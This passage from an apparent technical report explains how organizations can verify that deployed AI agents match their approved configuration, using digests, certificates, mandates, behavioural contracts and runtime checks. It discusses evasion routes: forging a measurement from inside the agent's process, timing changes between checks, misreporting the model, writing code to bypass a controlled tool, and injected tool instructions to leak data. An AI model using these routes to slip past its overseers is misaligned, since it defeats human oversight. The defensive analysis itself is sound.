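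The overall digest remains useful because it is short enough to include in every log entry, and one signature over it covers all ten components. Storing the ten component values as well takes almost no space.

A single digest of all the files joined end to end can miss a change to the agent. Somebody could move the last sentence of the prompt to the beginning of the next file, the description of the order tool. The prompt and the tool description would both be different, but the joined text and its digest would stay the same. In the manifest above, both D2 and D3 would change.

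### Bills of materials for agents

Component digests show which component changed, but not how important the change is. To sort changes by importance, software needs fields with a known meaning, such as one that records whether a human must approve each email.

Software companies use a bill of materials, which lists the packages in a product, to help customers find known vulnerabilities and check licences. Dutta and Moharir point out in *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) that such a list may show that an agent includes a browser library but not whether the agent can send an email without approval. Their version for agents refers to existing lists for packages and models and adds what the agent is allowed to do. Its fields cover digests of prompts, the source and permissions of each tool, what the agent remembers and for how long, the scope of its credentials, which actions need approval and what the logs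 record. A company can mark a field as unknown or not applicable, because Dutta and Moharir expect that a format requiring full disclosure of private prompts or credentials would fail in practice.

Dutta and Moharir described 13 open-source agents this way, including AutoGPT and OpenHands, and then made up to three random changes to each description, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step. Their comparison program found all 33 changes and correctly identified the type of each. The test was limited because they altered the same fields that the program compares and did not alter any running agent. They limit their own claim to changes that the format represents. Their format also covers 14 of the 16 capabilities in their comparison, while an ordinary software list covers 1, but they chose the 16, and no rival format scores anything on 13 of them.

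Their auditability scores may matter more to a company that adopts an open-source agent. The score reflects, among other things, whether an agent keeps adequate logs, controls changes to its prompts and stores digests of its tool descriptions. Coding agents had the highest average, 34.6 out of 100, and agents that answer from retrieved documents averaged 21.0. A company that adopts one of these agents will probably have to produce much of the manifest itself.

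A bill of materials depends on accurate declarations, as Dutta and Moharir acknowledge. If the retailer's file said that a clerk approved every email but the software had no such step, two versions of the file could match while both were wrong. The retailer therefore needs digests computed from the actual files to detect a change, and the descriptive fields to judge it. When it shares the list with outsiders, it can replace a long prompt with its digest to keep the wording private. This doesn't work for a short value such as the refund cap, because anyone could compute the digests of all the likely amounts and see which one matched.

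### Components that are hard to fix

For several components, the retailer can compute a digest of something, but the digest covers less than a reader might assume.

The model is the most important of these. If the retailer requested it by a model alias, a name that the provider can move to another version, the digest of the name would stay the same after the move. The manifest should name a fixed version if the provider offers one, as the retailer's does, and otherwise label the entry as an alias. Even with a fixed version, the retailer has to trust the provider, because it can't inspect the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. D1 covers the version that the retailer requests and the settings that it sends. A company that runs an openly available model on its own machines can also compute a digest of the weight files.

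Prompts often have blanks that the software fills in during each conversation. The retailer's template has one for today's date and another for current promotions. D2 covers only the template, so the manifest should also list each blank, where its content comes from, and what it may contain. The date is easy to restrict, but the promotions blank takes free text from a page that the marketing team edits. Anyone who can edit that page can write instructions into the system prompt without changing D2. The retailer could restrict the blank to a choice of approved texts, or add the promotions page to the manifest as a separate component.

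NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for running agents in an isolated container, has a plugin that puts a short block of text before each of the agent's turns, according to NVIDIA's *Architecture*. The block gives the container's name and summarizes the network and file rules, and the plugin sends an update if the rules change during a session. This helps the agent report accurately why the system blocked an action, but the model also reads text that is in no approved prompt file. Logging a digest of each filled prompt, next to the digest of the template, would let an investigator check later what the model received.

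With a remote tool, the retailer sees the description and the list of inputs but not the code. The company that runs the email service could start keeping a copy of every message without changing D5. If the retailer ran the email tool itself, it could add a digest of the code. But if a tool runs whatever commands the model writes, even a digest of its code places no limit on what the agent does with it.

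Container tags have a problem similar to that of model aliases, but with a better solution. Anyone who can publish to the registry, the server that stores container images, can usually move a tag such as "refund-agent:latest" to another image. Developers can avoid this by requesting the image by its digest. NVIDIA's *How can I guarantee the container image running my AI agent* (2026) describes how NemoClaw does this and uses an automated test to block any proposed code change that would bring back a movable tag. NVIDIA claims that this makes it impossible to replace the image silently, which is true for someone who controls only the registry. Someone who could also change the file containing the expected digest could substitute another image, and an image with the right digest may still download new code when it starts.

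D10 covers the rules for the agent's memory but not the notes, which belong in the log. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for systems of agents, gives an identifier to each set of material that the model works from. Its example lists a case record, a version of the policy and an incident timeline, along with what the software removed for privacy and a time after which the material is out of date. If the agent retries a step with different evidence or different memories, the software should issue a new identifier. The retailer could attach one of these identifiers to the refund at 14:02. But its software deletes the notes when a case closes, and no one can recover them from an identifier or a digest, so the retailer has to decide whether to keep the notes for as long as customers can dispute a refund.

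### Capabilities and context

The treatment of memory suggests a general way to decide what belongs in a manifest, by dividing what the model receives into capabilities and context. Capabilities are what the agent can do, which in practice means its model, its tools and the tools' definitions. They rarely change, and every change needs a new approval. Context is the conversation, the customer's order and the documents the agent looks up. It changes with every interaction, so nobody can approve it in advance, and the organization logs it instead.

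The software around the model can enforce this division because it handles tool definitions and customer emails separately before combining them into one sequence of text. It can refuse an unapproved tool definition and still let a customer's email through. The model cannot enforce the division, because it receives the combined text. The division also means the retailer doesn't need to hold a review every time a customer writes.

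The distinction between configuration and context is a less reliable guide to risk. Suppose the refund agent looks up the company's returns article to decide who qualifies, and somebody changes "within 30 days" to "within 300 days". The agent will start approving refunds it used to refuse, just as it would after an edit to its prompt. A false note in the agent's memory can have the same effect. The article counts as context because the agent retrieves it, although it may change less often than the tools do.

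The system prompt doesn't fit well with either the model or the tools. The organization writes it in advance, as it does a tool definition, but it grants the agent no new powers. A manifest that covers only the model and the tools leaves out the system prompt, and would have missed the edit to Grok's prompt in May 2025.

The retailer can classify components better by asking who can change each one and whether anyone at the company can review the change before the agent uses it. Staff write the system prompt and the returns article, so the manifest can include digests of both. Customers write the emails, so the retailer can only log them. The agent writes its case notes, so the retailer approves the rules for them and logs what the model read. This takes more thought than sorting by speed of change, and some components will still be hard to classify, such as a supplier's catalogue that staff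 could review but never do.

### How much to include

A narrow baseline that records only the model, prompt and tools is easy to maintain, and a mismatch is rarely a false alarm. But it would have missed the open network connection on Irregular's test machines, and it would miss a compromised currency library or the edited returns article.

A broad baseline catches these changes and many others that nobody needs to hear about. If the retailer added 40 help articles and staff edited each about once a month, the articles alone would cause roughly two mismatches every working day. Library updates would add more, and the alert about the email tool would be easy to miss among them.

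Component digests make a compromise possible, because the retailer can respond differently to changes in each component. A changed tool description or network rule could stop the agent until someone approves it. A changed help article could enter the manifest automatically once a second member of staff has approved the edit. A changed logging level could wait for a monthly review. Accepting library updates automatically is dangerous, because an attacker who has taken over a library would send malicious code through an update. These updates are so frequent that the retailer will want to accept them without review. For anything that handles money or customer data, a review is probably worth the delay, even though it also holds up genuine security fixes.

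Anything the retailer leaves variable should still have a line in the manifest, such as "case notes: contents not fixed, see memory rules". A later reader can then tell a deliberate choice from an oversight. Dutta and Moharir's "unknown" and "not applicable" serve a similar purpose.

### Checking the digest at launch

The simplest use of a stored digest is to check it before the agent starts. NemoClaw does this with what NVIDIA calls a blueprint, a versioned package that defines the agent's container, its default network and file rules, and its connections to model providers. The software finds the blueprint, checks that its version is compatible, computes its digest, and compares the digest with an expected value. It works out what to create, and creates it, only after these checks. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Runtime Uses Digest-Verified Blueprints for Tamper-Proof Agent Configurations?*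 (2026) states that if the digests differ, the launch fails before any part of the container exists. Stopping at that point does little harm because the agent has not started any task, such as a customer's refund, that could be left half-finished.

The check covers the blueprint at launch. NVIDIA's *Which Tool Manages the Full Lifecycle of a Secure AI Agent* (2026) lists commands that change the model provider and the network policy after set-up. Using them would not change the blueprint or its digest. An administrator can also switch off device pairing, a check on which devices may connect, by setting an environment variable outside the blueprint before the software builds the container image. This would presumably leave the digest unchanged too. The retailer would have to add such variables to its own manifest and take a new measurement whenever somebody used one of the listed commands.

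NemoClaw is also young and changes quickly. NVIDIA's *Release notes* (2026) describe it as an early preview, available since 16 March 2026, and record that version 0.0.143 retired the Model Router, a component that picked a model from a pool. The architecture page still explains how the router works. A retailer that copied its component list from the documentation would have included a part that no longer existed, so it is better to build the manifest from the installed files.

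A successful launch check shows that the blueprint matches the expected value, but that value may come from the publisher. NVIDIA describes the assurance as a match between the published configuration and the deployed one, and the retailer's head of support may never have seen either. For the check to enforce the retailer's decision, the expected value has to come from a record of what the retailer approved.

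## Tying the approval and the policy to the agent's credentials

At the retailer, the head of support approves the refund agent in a document, and an administrator separately gives the agent a key to the payment service. Nothing connects the approval to the key. If somebody edits the email tool's description on Friday evening, a comparison with the manifest will show a mismatch, but the payment service will still accept the key until someone reads the report and acts on it. Several recent designs aim to remove that delay by making the agent's access depend on its configuration, so that a changed agent can no longer issue refunds.

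Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, calls the problem silent capability escalation. In Zhou's example, an agent with a certificate for writing and testing code adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Its credentials stay valid because they identify the agent but not its tools.

Many agents hold credentials that can't be tied to an approval or a policy. A static key, for example, works for any agent that holds it, even if the agent has changed since it was approved. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that offer tools to agents, which found that 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard way for a service to issue limited tokens, which usually expire.

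### The approval record

To make access depend on approval, the retailer needs its decision in a form that a program can check. Its approval record for the refund agent has these fields:

| Field | Value | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | 112 | A log entry could not point to a particular approval |
| Agent | refund-agent | A different agent could run on this approval |
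| Manifest digest | 9f2c…41e7 | The approval would cover anything running under the name |
| Purpose | Refunds to the retailer's own customers | Staff could put the agent to work on supplier payments |
| Policy version | Refund policy 7 | Nobody could tell which cap the approver had accepted |
| Approver and role | Head of support, up to $200 a refund | Any employee's signature would do |
| Validity | 1 March to 31 December | The approval would never lapse |
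| Status check | Address of the list of withdrawn approvals | The retailer could not withdraw it before December |
| Signature | Made with the approver's key, over every field above | Anyone could rewrite the other fields |

As with updates to the manifest, the engineer who makes a change should not be the only person to approve it. The engineer who raised the cap to $500 on a busy Friday thought the change was sensible and would have signed for it. The new manifest would then have had a valid approval, and every later check would have passed, even though nobody else had seen the edit. Requiring a second person's signature also stops an intruder who takes over the engineer's account from approving anything alone.

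The second person needs to see the old and new wording side by side, not just their digests. Malkapuram, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems*, describe an example from FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for authorizing cloud services, where software agents collect evidence and officials approve it. Their log ties each approval to the evidence behind it, so an official can't later deny the approval and an agent can't swap the evidence unnoticed. The retailer could likewise tie its approval to a digest of the comparison and test results that the head of support received. The digest would prove what the head of support was shown, but not whether they read it. Ganesan acknowledges that frequent approval requests tire people, and that only user studies could show whether people review them carefully.

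### A certificate that covers the model and tools

Zhou puts the approved configuration into the certificate with which the agent proves its identity. The design extends X.509, the format of the certificates that websites use, and a certificate contains:

- the agent's identifier, and that of its parent, the person, organization or agent that issued the certificate
- the agent's public key
- the model's provider, name and version
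- a tool manifest, with an identifier, version, digest and permissions for each tool
- limits on how sensitive a credential the agent may use, how many further levels of agents may follow it, which models it may use and how many requests it may make
- a reproducibility level (full, statistical or none), meaning how closely the agent's output should match if someone runs the same input again
- a start date, an end date and the issuer's signature

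An agent with no reproducibility level drops one tier of trust, because nobody can check its model by running recorded inputs again.

The main rule compares two digests:

H(current tool manifest) = H(certified tool manifest)

The refund agent gets access only while its current tool manifest matches the approved one. If someone edits the email tool's description, the two no longer match, and the agent loses access at its next request. Case notes and customers' messages are not in the manifest, so they don't affect the result.

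When an agent asks to use a credential, such as the key to the payment service, the verifier takes four steps and refuses if any of them fails:

1. It follows the chain of certificates from an issuer it already trusts down to the agent, checking each signature and checking that nobody has passed on more authority than they had.
2. It computes the digest of the agent's current tools and compares it with the certified one.
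3. It checks that the agent's limits allow a credential this sensitive.
4. It checks that nobody has revoked the agent's certificate.

The published steps don't compare the end date with the current time, so an implementer has to add that check. The certificate also has no field for the system prompt or the business policy, but the retailer can cover both by certifying the digest of its whole manifest. Getting a reliable list of current tools for step 2 is harder. If the agent supplies the list, a compromised agent can supply the approved one, so the rule is reliable only if whoever takes the measurement is trustworthy.

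Every approved change requires a new certificate. Zhou estimates that ten tools with weekly updates would need about 520 certificate operations a year and considers the overhead negligible, since each takes under 100 microseconds. But that counts only computing time. Zhou also requires a person or organization to reauthorize every change, which means two reviews every working day. To reduce this work, Zhou suggests certificates that renew automatically and entries that accept a range of versions, such as any 2.x release of a search tool. The retailer should not accept a range for its refund tool, for the same reason that it should not accept library updates automatically.

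### Why limits may only shrink

Agents can hand work to other agents. Suppose the refund agent is allowed to create helpers at busy times and issue their certificates. If it could give a helper a $2,000 cap, an intruder who controlled the refund agent could get around its $200 cap by creating such a helper. The helper's certificate would pass the enforcement point's check.

Zhou therefore requires every certificate to stay within its issuer's limits. If u issues a certificate to v, then:

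sensitivity(v) ≤ sensitivity(u)

depth(v) < depth(u)

models(v) ⊆ models(u)

rate(v) ≤ rate(u)

Depth is the number of further levels allowed, and it must fall at every step. An agent with a depth of 2 can create a helper with a depth of 1, which can create one with a depth of 0, which can't create any. Since no step can raise a limit, no agent in the chain can have more authority than the person at the top granted. The retailer would add its refund cap as a fifth limit.

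The rule limits each agent separately, so a parent limited to 100 requests an hour can have ten helpers with the same limit, which together can make 1,000 requests an hour. A daily limit on total refunds therefore has to be a budget that all the helpers share. The rule also doesn't compare tools, so a helper could have a tool that its parent lacks.

In *AI Identity*, a survey of standards and research, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) agree that authority should narrow at each step of delegation, but they found that no deployed protocol can prove which person authorized an action three or four steps down the chain. OAuth handles one step well. Beyond that, services have no common vocabulary for permissions, so a program often can't tell whether "manage orders" at one company is wider or narrower than "issue refunds" at another. The narrowing rule is much easier to apply inside a single company,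 which can define its own terms.

### What Zhou's tests found

Zhou built the system and measured it on a laptop. Verifying a chain of certificates took about 97 microseconds, and computing the digest of ten tools took about 5. Zhou then ran a research assistant made of five agents, all calling Anthropic's Claude models. The checks and the log took up roughly 10 milliseconds of a run that lasted about 60 seconds, mostly for writing log entries, so checking every request adds little delay.

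Zhou also staged seven attacks on the assistant:

| Attack | What gave it away |
|---|---|
| An agent used a tool it was not certified for | The tool was missing from the manifest |
| An agent switched to a cheaper model | The model differed from the certified one |
| Someone replaced a tool's code | The manifest digest changed |
| An agent acted without a valid delegation | No chain of certificates led to it |
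| An agent delegated beyond its permitted depth | The limits did not shrink |
| Someone altered the log | The hash chain broke |
| An agent returned an attacker's text as its model's output | A replay of the input gave a different answer |

The system detected all seven. OAuth detected none, and neither did OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for recording what software does.

These results show that the checks work as designed, but not how well the system would withstand an attacker who knows the design. Zhou chose the attacks, and each one breaks a rule that the system was built to enforce. The comparison is also lopsided. OAuth controls whether a program may have access, and OpenTelemetry helps engineers find faults, so neither could detect a changed tool manifest. A fairer baseline would have been a simple script that compares the agent's files with a stored manifest every minute.

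The certificate listed Claude Sonnet 4, but the agent used Claude Haiku 4.5. The system detected the switch because the agent reported the model it was using, so an agent that misreported its model would have passed this check. Zhou's own analysis lists model substitution as an attack the system would miss without replay checks.

The system raised no false alarms in 90 runs without an attack. If the true rate of false alarms were p per run, the chance of seeing none in 90 runs would be (1 − p)^90. This falls to 5% when p is about 3.3%, so the test rules out only higher rates with 95% confidence. A retailer with 1,000 runs a day could still have about 30 of them falsely refused. The test also provides little evidence about the most likely source of false alarms, an approved update that nobody recorded.

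### A credential for each action

A proposal called Accountability-Gated Deployment starts from the action instead of the agent, with the rule "no credential, no action". An individual wrote it in January 2026 in response to a request for information from NIST, the US standards institute, and later attached it to a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Erik P's *Response to Consultation* compares the proposal to a cash machine, which pays out only after several institutions have each checked their part of the transaction.

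The credential contains the agent's identifier, a configuration digest, the permitted classes of action, the validity dates, a way to check for revocation, and the issuer's name and signature. It also lists the developer, deployer and operator, so that an insurer or a court can tell who is responsible for a loss. Zhou's certificate identifies only the agent and its issuer. The permitted classes of action come from a fixed set that includes "financial.payment" and "communication.message". A program can match these against a request more easily than it can interpret the free-text purpose in the retailer's approval record.

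Suppose the refund agent asks to pay a customer $180. The enforcement point extracts the credentials from the request and verifies the agent's identity. It then checks the credential's issuer, dates, permitted actions and configuration digest, and confirms that the credential belongs to this request. If everything passes, it issues a short-lived token for this one refund, the payment service accepts the token, and the enforcement point signs a receipt. A thief who copied the token could at most try to repeat that refund. If any check fails, the enforcement point refuses the request and signs a receipt with the reason. For robots and other machinery, there is an extra check on physical safety devices.

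Erik P leaves open what the configuration digest covers. The main text describes it as a fingerprint of the running agent, including its model, software, tools and deployment settings, but the table of fields defines it as a digest of a "provenance attestation", a statement about the agent. If someone changed the agent but not the statement, a digest of the statement would still match. The proposal lists tests that an implementation should pass, such as refusing an agent whose configuration has drifted, but reports no results. Its author has filed patent applications in the area.

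### A key in hardware and a mandate from a person

Ganesan is more concerned with stolen credentials. In the 2025 attack on Nx, a set of software development tools, malicious packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The credentials were files on disk, so the attackers could use them elsewhere.

The Agent Authenticator is a separate program that keeps the agent's keys in secure hardware and signs requests on its behalf, so the agent never holds a key. Each key works with only one service. The design borrows from passkeys, the hardware-held keys that let people log in to websites with a fingerprint or PIN. A browser decides which site a passkey may sign for, so a fake site can't trick the user. Similarly, the software that runs the agent takes the service's address from the live connection, so a hidden instruction in an email can't make the model sign in somewhere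 else.

A person sets the agent's powers in a mandate. The mandate identifies the agent's key, lists the allowed services and actions, and specifies which actions need fresh approval, whether the agent may delegate, and when the mandate expires. The person signs a digest of the mandate with an ordinary passkey. For the retailer, the mandate could allow refunds up to $200 and require fresh approval for anything larger. If a customer is owed $350, the clerk's phone would show the exact refund, and the clerk's signature would approve only that refund.

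The service that receives a request checks, in order, that:

1. the credential exists and nobody has revoked it
2. the request is for this service
3. the challenge, a random value the service sent, is fresh
4. the signature is valid
5. a counter has gone up since the last request, since a repeated value suggests that someone has cloned the key
6. the mandate is the registered one and has not expired
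7. the mandate allows the action
8. the hardware protection is strong enough
9. a person has approved the action, if it needs approval

None of these steps checks the prompt or the tools. On a laptop, someone could rewrite the agent's prompt and the mandate would still apply, because it identifies a key, not a configuration. In the strictest cloud version, the hardware releases keys only to software whose measurement matches an expected value, so the prompt and tools are checked only if that measurement includes them. Ganesan's mandate and Zhou's certificate address different parts of the problem, and the retailer could combine them by adding its manifest digest to the mandate. But Ganesan has not built the system or measured anything, and concedes that an administrator on a developer's machine could defeat the check on which program is requesting a signature.

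It also matters who signs. In the design by Malkapuram and colleagues, an agent creates its own key and uses it to sign its list of skills, which it publishes on a card for other agents to read. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key declared those skills, but nobody else has approved them, so an agent that acquired a new tool could sign a longer list. In Zhou's design the parent signs, so an agent can't certify its own changes.

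### Rules of conduct

Certificates and mandates cover what an agent consists of and what it may use. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, adds rules about how it must behave. A contract has four parts:

C = (P, I, G, R)

P is the set of preconditions, which must hold before the agent starts. For the refund agent, one precondition might be that the order exists. I is the set of invariants, which must hold throughout, such as never revealing another customer's address. G contains governance rules on spending and tool use, such as the $200 cap. R describes how to recover from a lapse, for instance by rewriting a rude reply before sending it.

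A single violation of a hard rule breaches the contract, but the agent may break a soft rule if it recovers quickly. An agent satisfies its contract at level (p, δ, k) if each of these conditions holds with probability at least p: it breaks no hard rule during a session, and whenever its compliance with the soft rules falls below 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

With p = 0.99, an agent could break a hard rule in ten sessions out of a thousand and still satisfy its contract. Bhardwaj tested seven models in 1,980 sessions, and compliance with hard rules ranged from 88% to 100%. The software also found 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed because they had nothing to check against. The checks took under 10 milliseconds per action. A contract is useful for tone and procedure, but the retailer should still apply its refund cap at the enforcement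 point, which can refuse every refund above $200.

Otsuka and colleagues describe these contracts as part of the agent's identity record, attached when the organization issues the record. But the formal definition has no field for an identity or a manifest, so the retailer would have to add the contract to the manifest itself. Loosening a rule would then change the manifest digest, and the agent would lose its approval.

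A company might want a second agent to check the first one's refunds. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested the earlier paper's assumption about how to combine the reliability of several agents and found that it fails. Across 18,000 tasks that one agent handed to another, two copies of the same model both failed on 90% of the tasks where either failed. Suppose each agent fails on 5% of tasks. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.25%. At the overlap in this test, both would fail on about 4.7%, so the second agent would add almost no protection. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap significantly. The experiment didn't involve reviewing configuration changes, but it is a reason not to replace the second human approver with another copy of the refund agent's model.

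### Expiry and revocation

Otsuka and colleagues point out that an agent may run for days and that its token can stay valid long after the reasons for issuing it have changed. The services that accept the token usually have no direct connection to the issuer.

An expiry time limits the damage an agent can do after its approval is withdrawn, without requiring any communication. If the agent receives an eight-hour token at 9:00 and the retailer withdraws its approval at 9:10, the agent can issue refunds until 17:00. With a five-minute credential, it has to stop by 9:15. Short-lived credentials need automatic renewal, and the system has to check the approval record each time. If it renews the credential for any program that still holds the old one, the agent effectively has a permanent credential.

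Revoking a credential ends access before its expiry date. The enforcement point can check a list of revoked credentials at each request, which is simple, but every refund then depends on the list being available. Erik P would refuse payments if the list were unreachable and let minor, reversible actions rely on a recent lookup for a limited time. Alternatively, the issuer can notify every service as soon as it withdraws a credential, as in the Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol, a standard from the OpenID Foundation. A service that has not subscribed will keep accepting the credential, so the retailer also needs short expiry times.

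Someone also has to decide what triggers a revocation. Ganesan lists five triggers: the mandate expires, an administrator decides to revoke, the approver's login session ends, a hardware or software check fails, or the log has a break. To guard against stolen tokens, services can also tie each token to a private key and require a new signature from that key with each request. A thief who copies the token from a log then can't use it without the key.

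### When the agent stays the same

An agent can lose its claim to access even if it hasn't changed. Suppose fraud rises in November and the finance team lowers the refund cap from $200 to $100. The agent still has the approved model, prompt and tools. If the policy is part of the manifest, installing the new one changes the digest, and every refund stops until the head of support signs again. Otherwise, refunds continue under a policy the approver has never seen.

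*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) recommends putting limits that change faster than the agent's behaviour in a separate document, called an operating envelope, with its own version number. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that the policy's owner should sign each version. The retailer could do both by writing its approval record to allow policy 7 or any later version that finance has signed and that only lowers the cap. A higher cap would need a new approval. The enforcement point would then check the agent's other nine components against the manifest and look up the current policy separately.

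If the retailer lowers the cap to $100, the refund agent's prompt still states $200, so the model would promise a customer a refund of $180 and the enforcement point would refuse to pay it. The retailer therefore also has to edit the prompt and get the usual approval for the edit. Until the new prompt is in use, the retailer could send refunds between $100 and $200 to a clerk.

The enforcement point also needs to receive the new policy. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) separates what an agent must do from what it may assume about its surroundings. In its example, an agent must issue refunds only within the authorized limit and may assume that a policy service supplies valid information. If the service still gives the limit as $200 after finance has lowered it, the agent complies with the contract but the retailer overpays. Malkapuram and colleagues include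 a digest of the current policy and its version in each log entry, which would help the retailer find those refunds later.

The approver's authority can change too. Suppose the head of support leaves in October. The signature on record No. 112 will still verify, because leaving a job doesn't affect a key. Zhou's chain of certificates includes the people who issue them, but the published steps check only the agent's own certificate for revocation. An implementer should check every certificate in the chain.

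Revoking the departed manager's certificate would then stop the refund agent and any other agent that depends on that certificate. For an ordinary departure, the retailer could leave existing approvals in force for 30 days while a successor reviews and signs them again, but accept no new ones signed with the old key. If someone has stolen the key, the retailer has to reject every approval signed since the theft. It can't rely on the dates in those records, because the thief can put any date on an approval. The digests that the retailer sends to its auditor each evening would show which approvals were in the log before the theft.

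## Comparing the running agent with its approval

Approval record No. 112 covers the manifest with digest 9f2c…41e7, and the enforcement point can refuse refund requests from an agent with any other digest. First, something has to measure what the agent is running. The agent is a poor choice for this because it can report the approved model and tools even when it is running others.

### Who takes the measurement

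| Measured by | What it can observe | Who could falsify the result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Whatever its software or its model reports | The agent, and anyone who has changed it |
| Code in the same process | The prompt, tool list and model name in memory | Any other code in that process |
| The host | Files, the container image and network rules | An administrator of the machine, or an intruder with the same access |
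| A gateway | Requests to the model and the tools | Whoever runs the gateway, or an agent that finds another route |
| A separate monitor | Settings, files and logs from other systems | Whoever controls those systems or the monitor |

Code inside the agent's process can read the prompt and the tool list directly from memory, so it can catch an engineer's forgotten edit. It offers much less protection against tampering. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that an agent that can write code could bypass guardrails running inside its own process. A measuring function in that process has the same weakness. An attacker who took over the refund agent's currency library could use it to replace the function with one that always returns 9f2c…41e7.

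The host is the machine or platform that runs the agent's container. It can compute digests of the container image and of files on disk without relying on the agent's reports. But it doesn't normally observe the finished prompt, which the agent's software assembles in memory by filling in the template's blanks.

A gateway is a program that the agent's traffic passes through. If it stands between the agent and the model provider, it can usually read the full system prompt, the tool definitions and the requested model in each request. It therefore measures what the model is about to receive, including any text a plugin has added. To do this it has to decrypt the traffic, which gives it access to customers' messages. It also has to compare the template's fixed wording and check that each blank holds only permitted content. A gateway can't inspect the agent's libraries, and it misses traffic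 that takes another route. Kaptein and colleagues warn that an agent with permission to run code can start other programs or call a service directly, so the network rules have to block every path around the gateway.

A separate monitor runs on another machine, under an account that the agent's engineers don't control. It might fetch the live network rules from the cloud platform and compare them with the manifest. A monitor that only reads logs can raise an alarm but can't prevent an action, because it sees the action only after it has happened. Kaptein and colleagues note that reading logs is the only option when a company uses another firm's agent service that supplies logs but no way to intercept actions.

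No single measurer covers all ten components of the refund agent. The retailer could use a gateway to measure the prompt, the tool definitions and the requested model, and the host to measure the container image. A monitor could get the permissions, the refund policy and the network rules from the systems that enforce them. An administrator could falsify the host's measurement, so an outsider who doesn't trust the retailer's staff would want measurements signed by the hardware.

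### A digest check when a task starts

Kaptein and colleagues propose a central component, the Policy Engine, that evaluates the actions of all an organization's agents. The organization registers each agent by recording its purpose, owner, risk class and tools, along with a digest of its definition. At the start of each task, the engine recomputes the digest from the running agent's definition and compares it with the recorded one.

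The comparison is one of many policies, each of which returns a score from 0 to 1 for the probability of a violation. The engine combines the scores like this:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

Suppose two other policies return 0.1 and 0.2. If the digests match, the integrity policy returns 0 and v = 1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 1) = 0.28, which the organization may be willing to accept. If they differ, the integrity policy returns 1, so the last factor becomes 0 and v = 1, whatever the other scores are. The engine then rejects the agent before it does any work. For a legitimate change, the organization registers the agent again, which creates a new digest and retires the old one.

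The check is meant to detect agents that modify themselves. One example in the paper is an agent that writes its own email function and so bypasses the email tool that the organization controls. A check at the start of a task would not detect this function until the next task, and then only if the digest covers code that the agent has written.

Kaptein and colleagues distinguish voluntary checks, which an agent can skip, from enforced checks, which every action has to pass through, and they accept only enforced checks as a guarantee. They describe an existing product from Kyvvu, a company where at least two of them work, in which the agent calls the engine before each step. The retailer would have to ask what happens when a modified agent leaves out the call, and which component supplies the "running definition" for the digest. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, so it doesn't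 show how well the check works in practice.

### Tests with swapped models, tools and prompts

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) ran experiments on eight simulated organizations whose agents send each other requests. They ran most of the attacks inside one organization and added a second for attacks that cross between organizations. Just before an agent's model runs, their program compares the model's name, one approved tool (a web search), and a SHA-256 digest of the system prompt with values recorded when the agent was set up. If any of them differs, the program refuses the request.

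Each attack had 75 trials, with five wordings run three times on each of five models. A panel of five AI models then judged whether the attack had been stopped. Eight trials of the altered prompt without the check failed for technical reasons, leaving 67.

| Change to the agent | Stopped without the check | Stopped with the check |
|---|---|---|
| A different model | 0% | 100% |
| A replaced search tool | 81% | 100% |
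| An altered system prompt | 27% | 100% |

The middle column shows how often the agent's model refused to go along with the attack. The replaced search tool returned false content and an instruction to leak data, and the models usually treated this as harmful. However, they followed the altered prompt in most trials. The swapped-in model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did the work it was given because it had no information showing that the organization had approved a different model. Most of the models in these tests were fairly old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Newer ones may well refuse more of the altered prompts, but using a better model would not help against a swap.

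The perfect scores in the last column mainly confirm that the program does what its code specifies, since a program that compares two values gives the same answer every time. The tool check is narrower than a digest. It compares only the names of the tool's function and the module that contains it, so an attacker could presumably rewrite the body of the function, keep both names, and pass.

Nguyen and Husain describe their checks as simple comparisons within the same process, not signed reports, and say that a signature would add nothing because no separate party takes the measurement. They ran everything in a single-process simulation and didn't measure the container or the host. The program checks an agent once, when a request first arrives, and doesn't check other agents that the request reaches later. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often with all the system's defences on (92%) as with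 none (91%), but these tasks didn't include an approved update that nobody had recorded.

They also released a software package in which each request carries a signed report of what the calling agent is running. The caller's own host produces the report, so the recipient can use it to detect an unauthorized change if the host is trustworthy, but a compromised host could falsify it undetected. The test results come from the simulation, not from this package.

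### How often to check

Suppose the refund agent takes 40 actions a minute, day and night, and a checker compares it with the manifest every hour. If r is the number of actions a minute and T the number of minutes between checks, a lasting change made at a random moment goes undetected for, on average:

T / 2 = 30 minutes

r × T / 2 = 40 × 30 = 1,200 actions

A change made just after a check goes undetected for 60 minutes, during which the agent takes 2,400 actions. If somebody reverses a change after d minutes, where d is less than T, the probability that a check occurs before the reversal is d / T. For a six-minute change, that is 6 / 60, or one time in ten. The other nine times, the agent takes 240 actions under an unapproved configuration and the checker reports nothing.

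An intruder who knows the schedule can avoid detection by making a change just after one check and reversing it just before the next. To prevent this, the retailer could run the check at a random minute in each hour. The average delay would rise slightly, to 35 minutes and 1,400 actions, but a change that lasted for most of an hour would probably be found.

The next table compares four schedules, assuming that the retailer deploys the agent once a week and that the agent handles one refund case at a time, with ten actions per case.

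| When the check runs | Average delay | Average actions before detection | Chance of detecting a six-minute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| At each deployment | 3.5 days | 201,600 | 1 in 1,680 |
| Every hour | 30 minutes | 1,200 | 1 in 10 |
| At the start of each case | 7.5 seconds | 5 | Certain |
| Before each action | Under a second | None | Certain |

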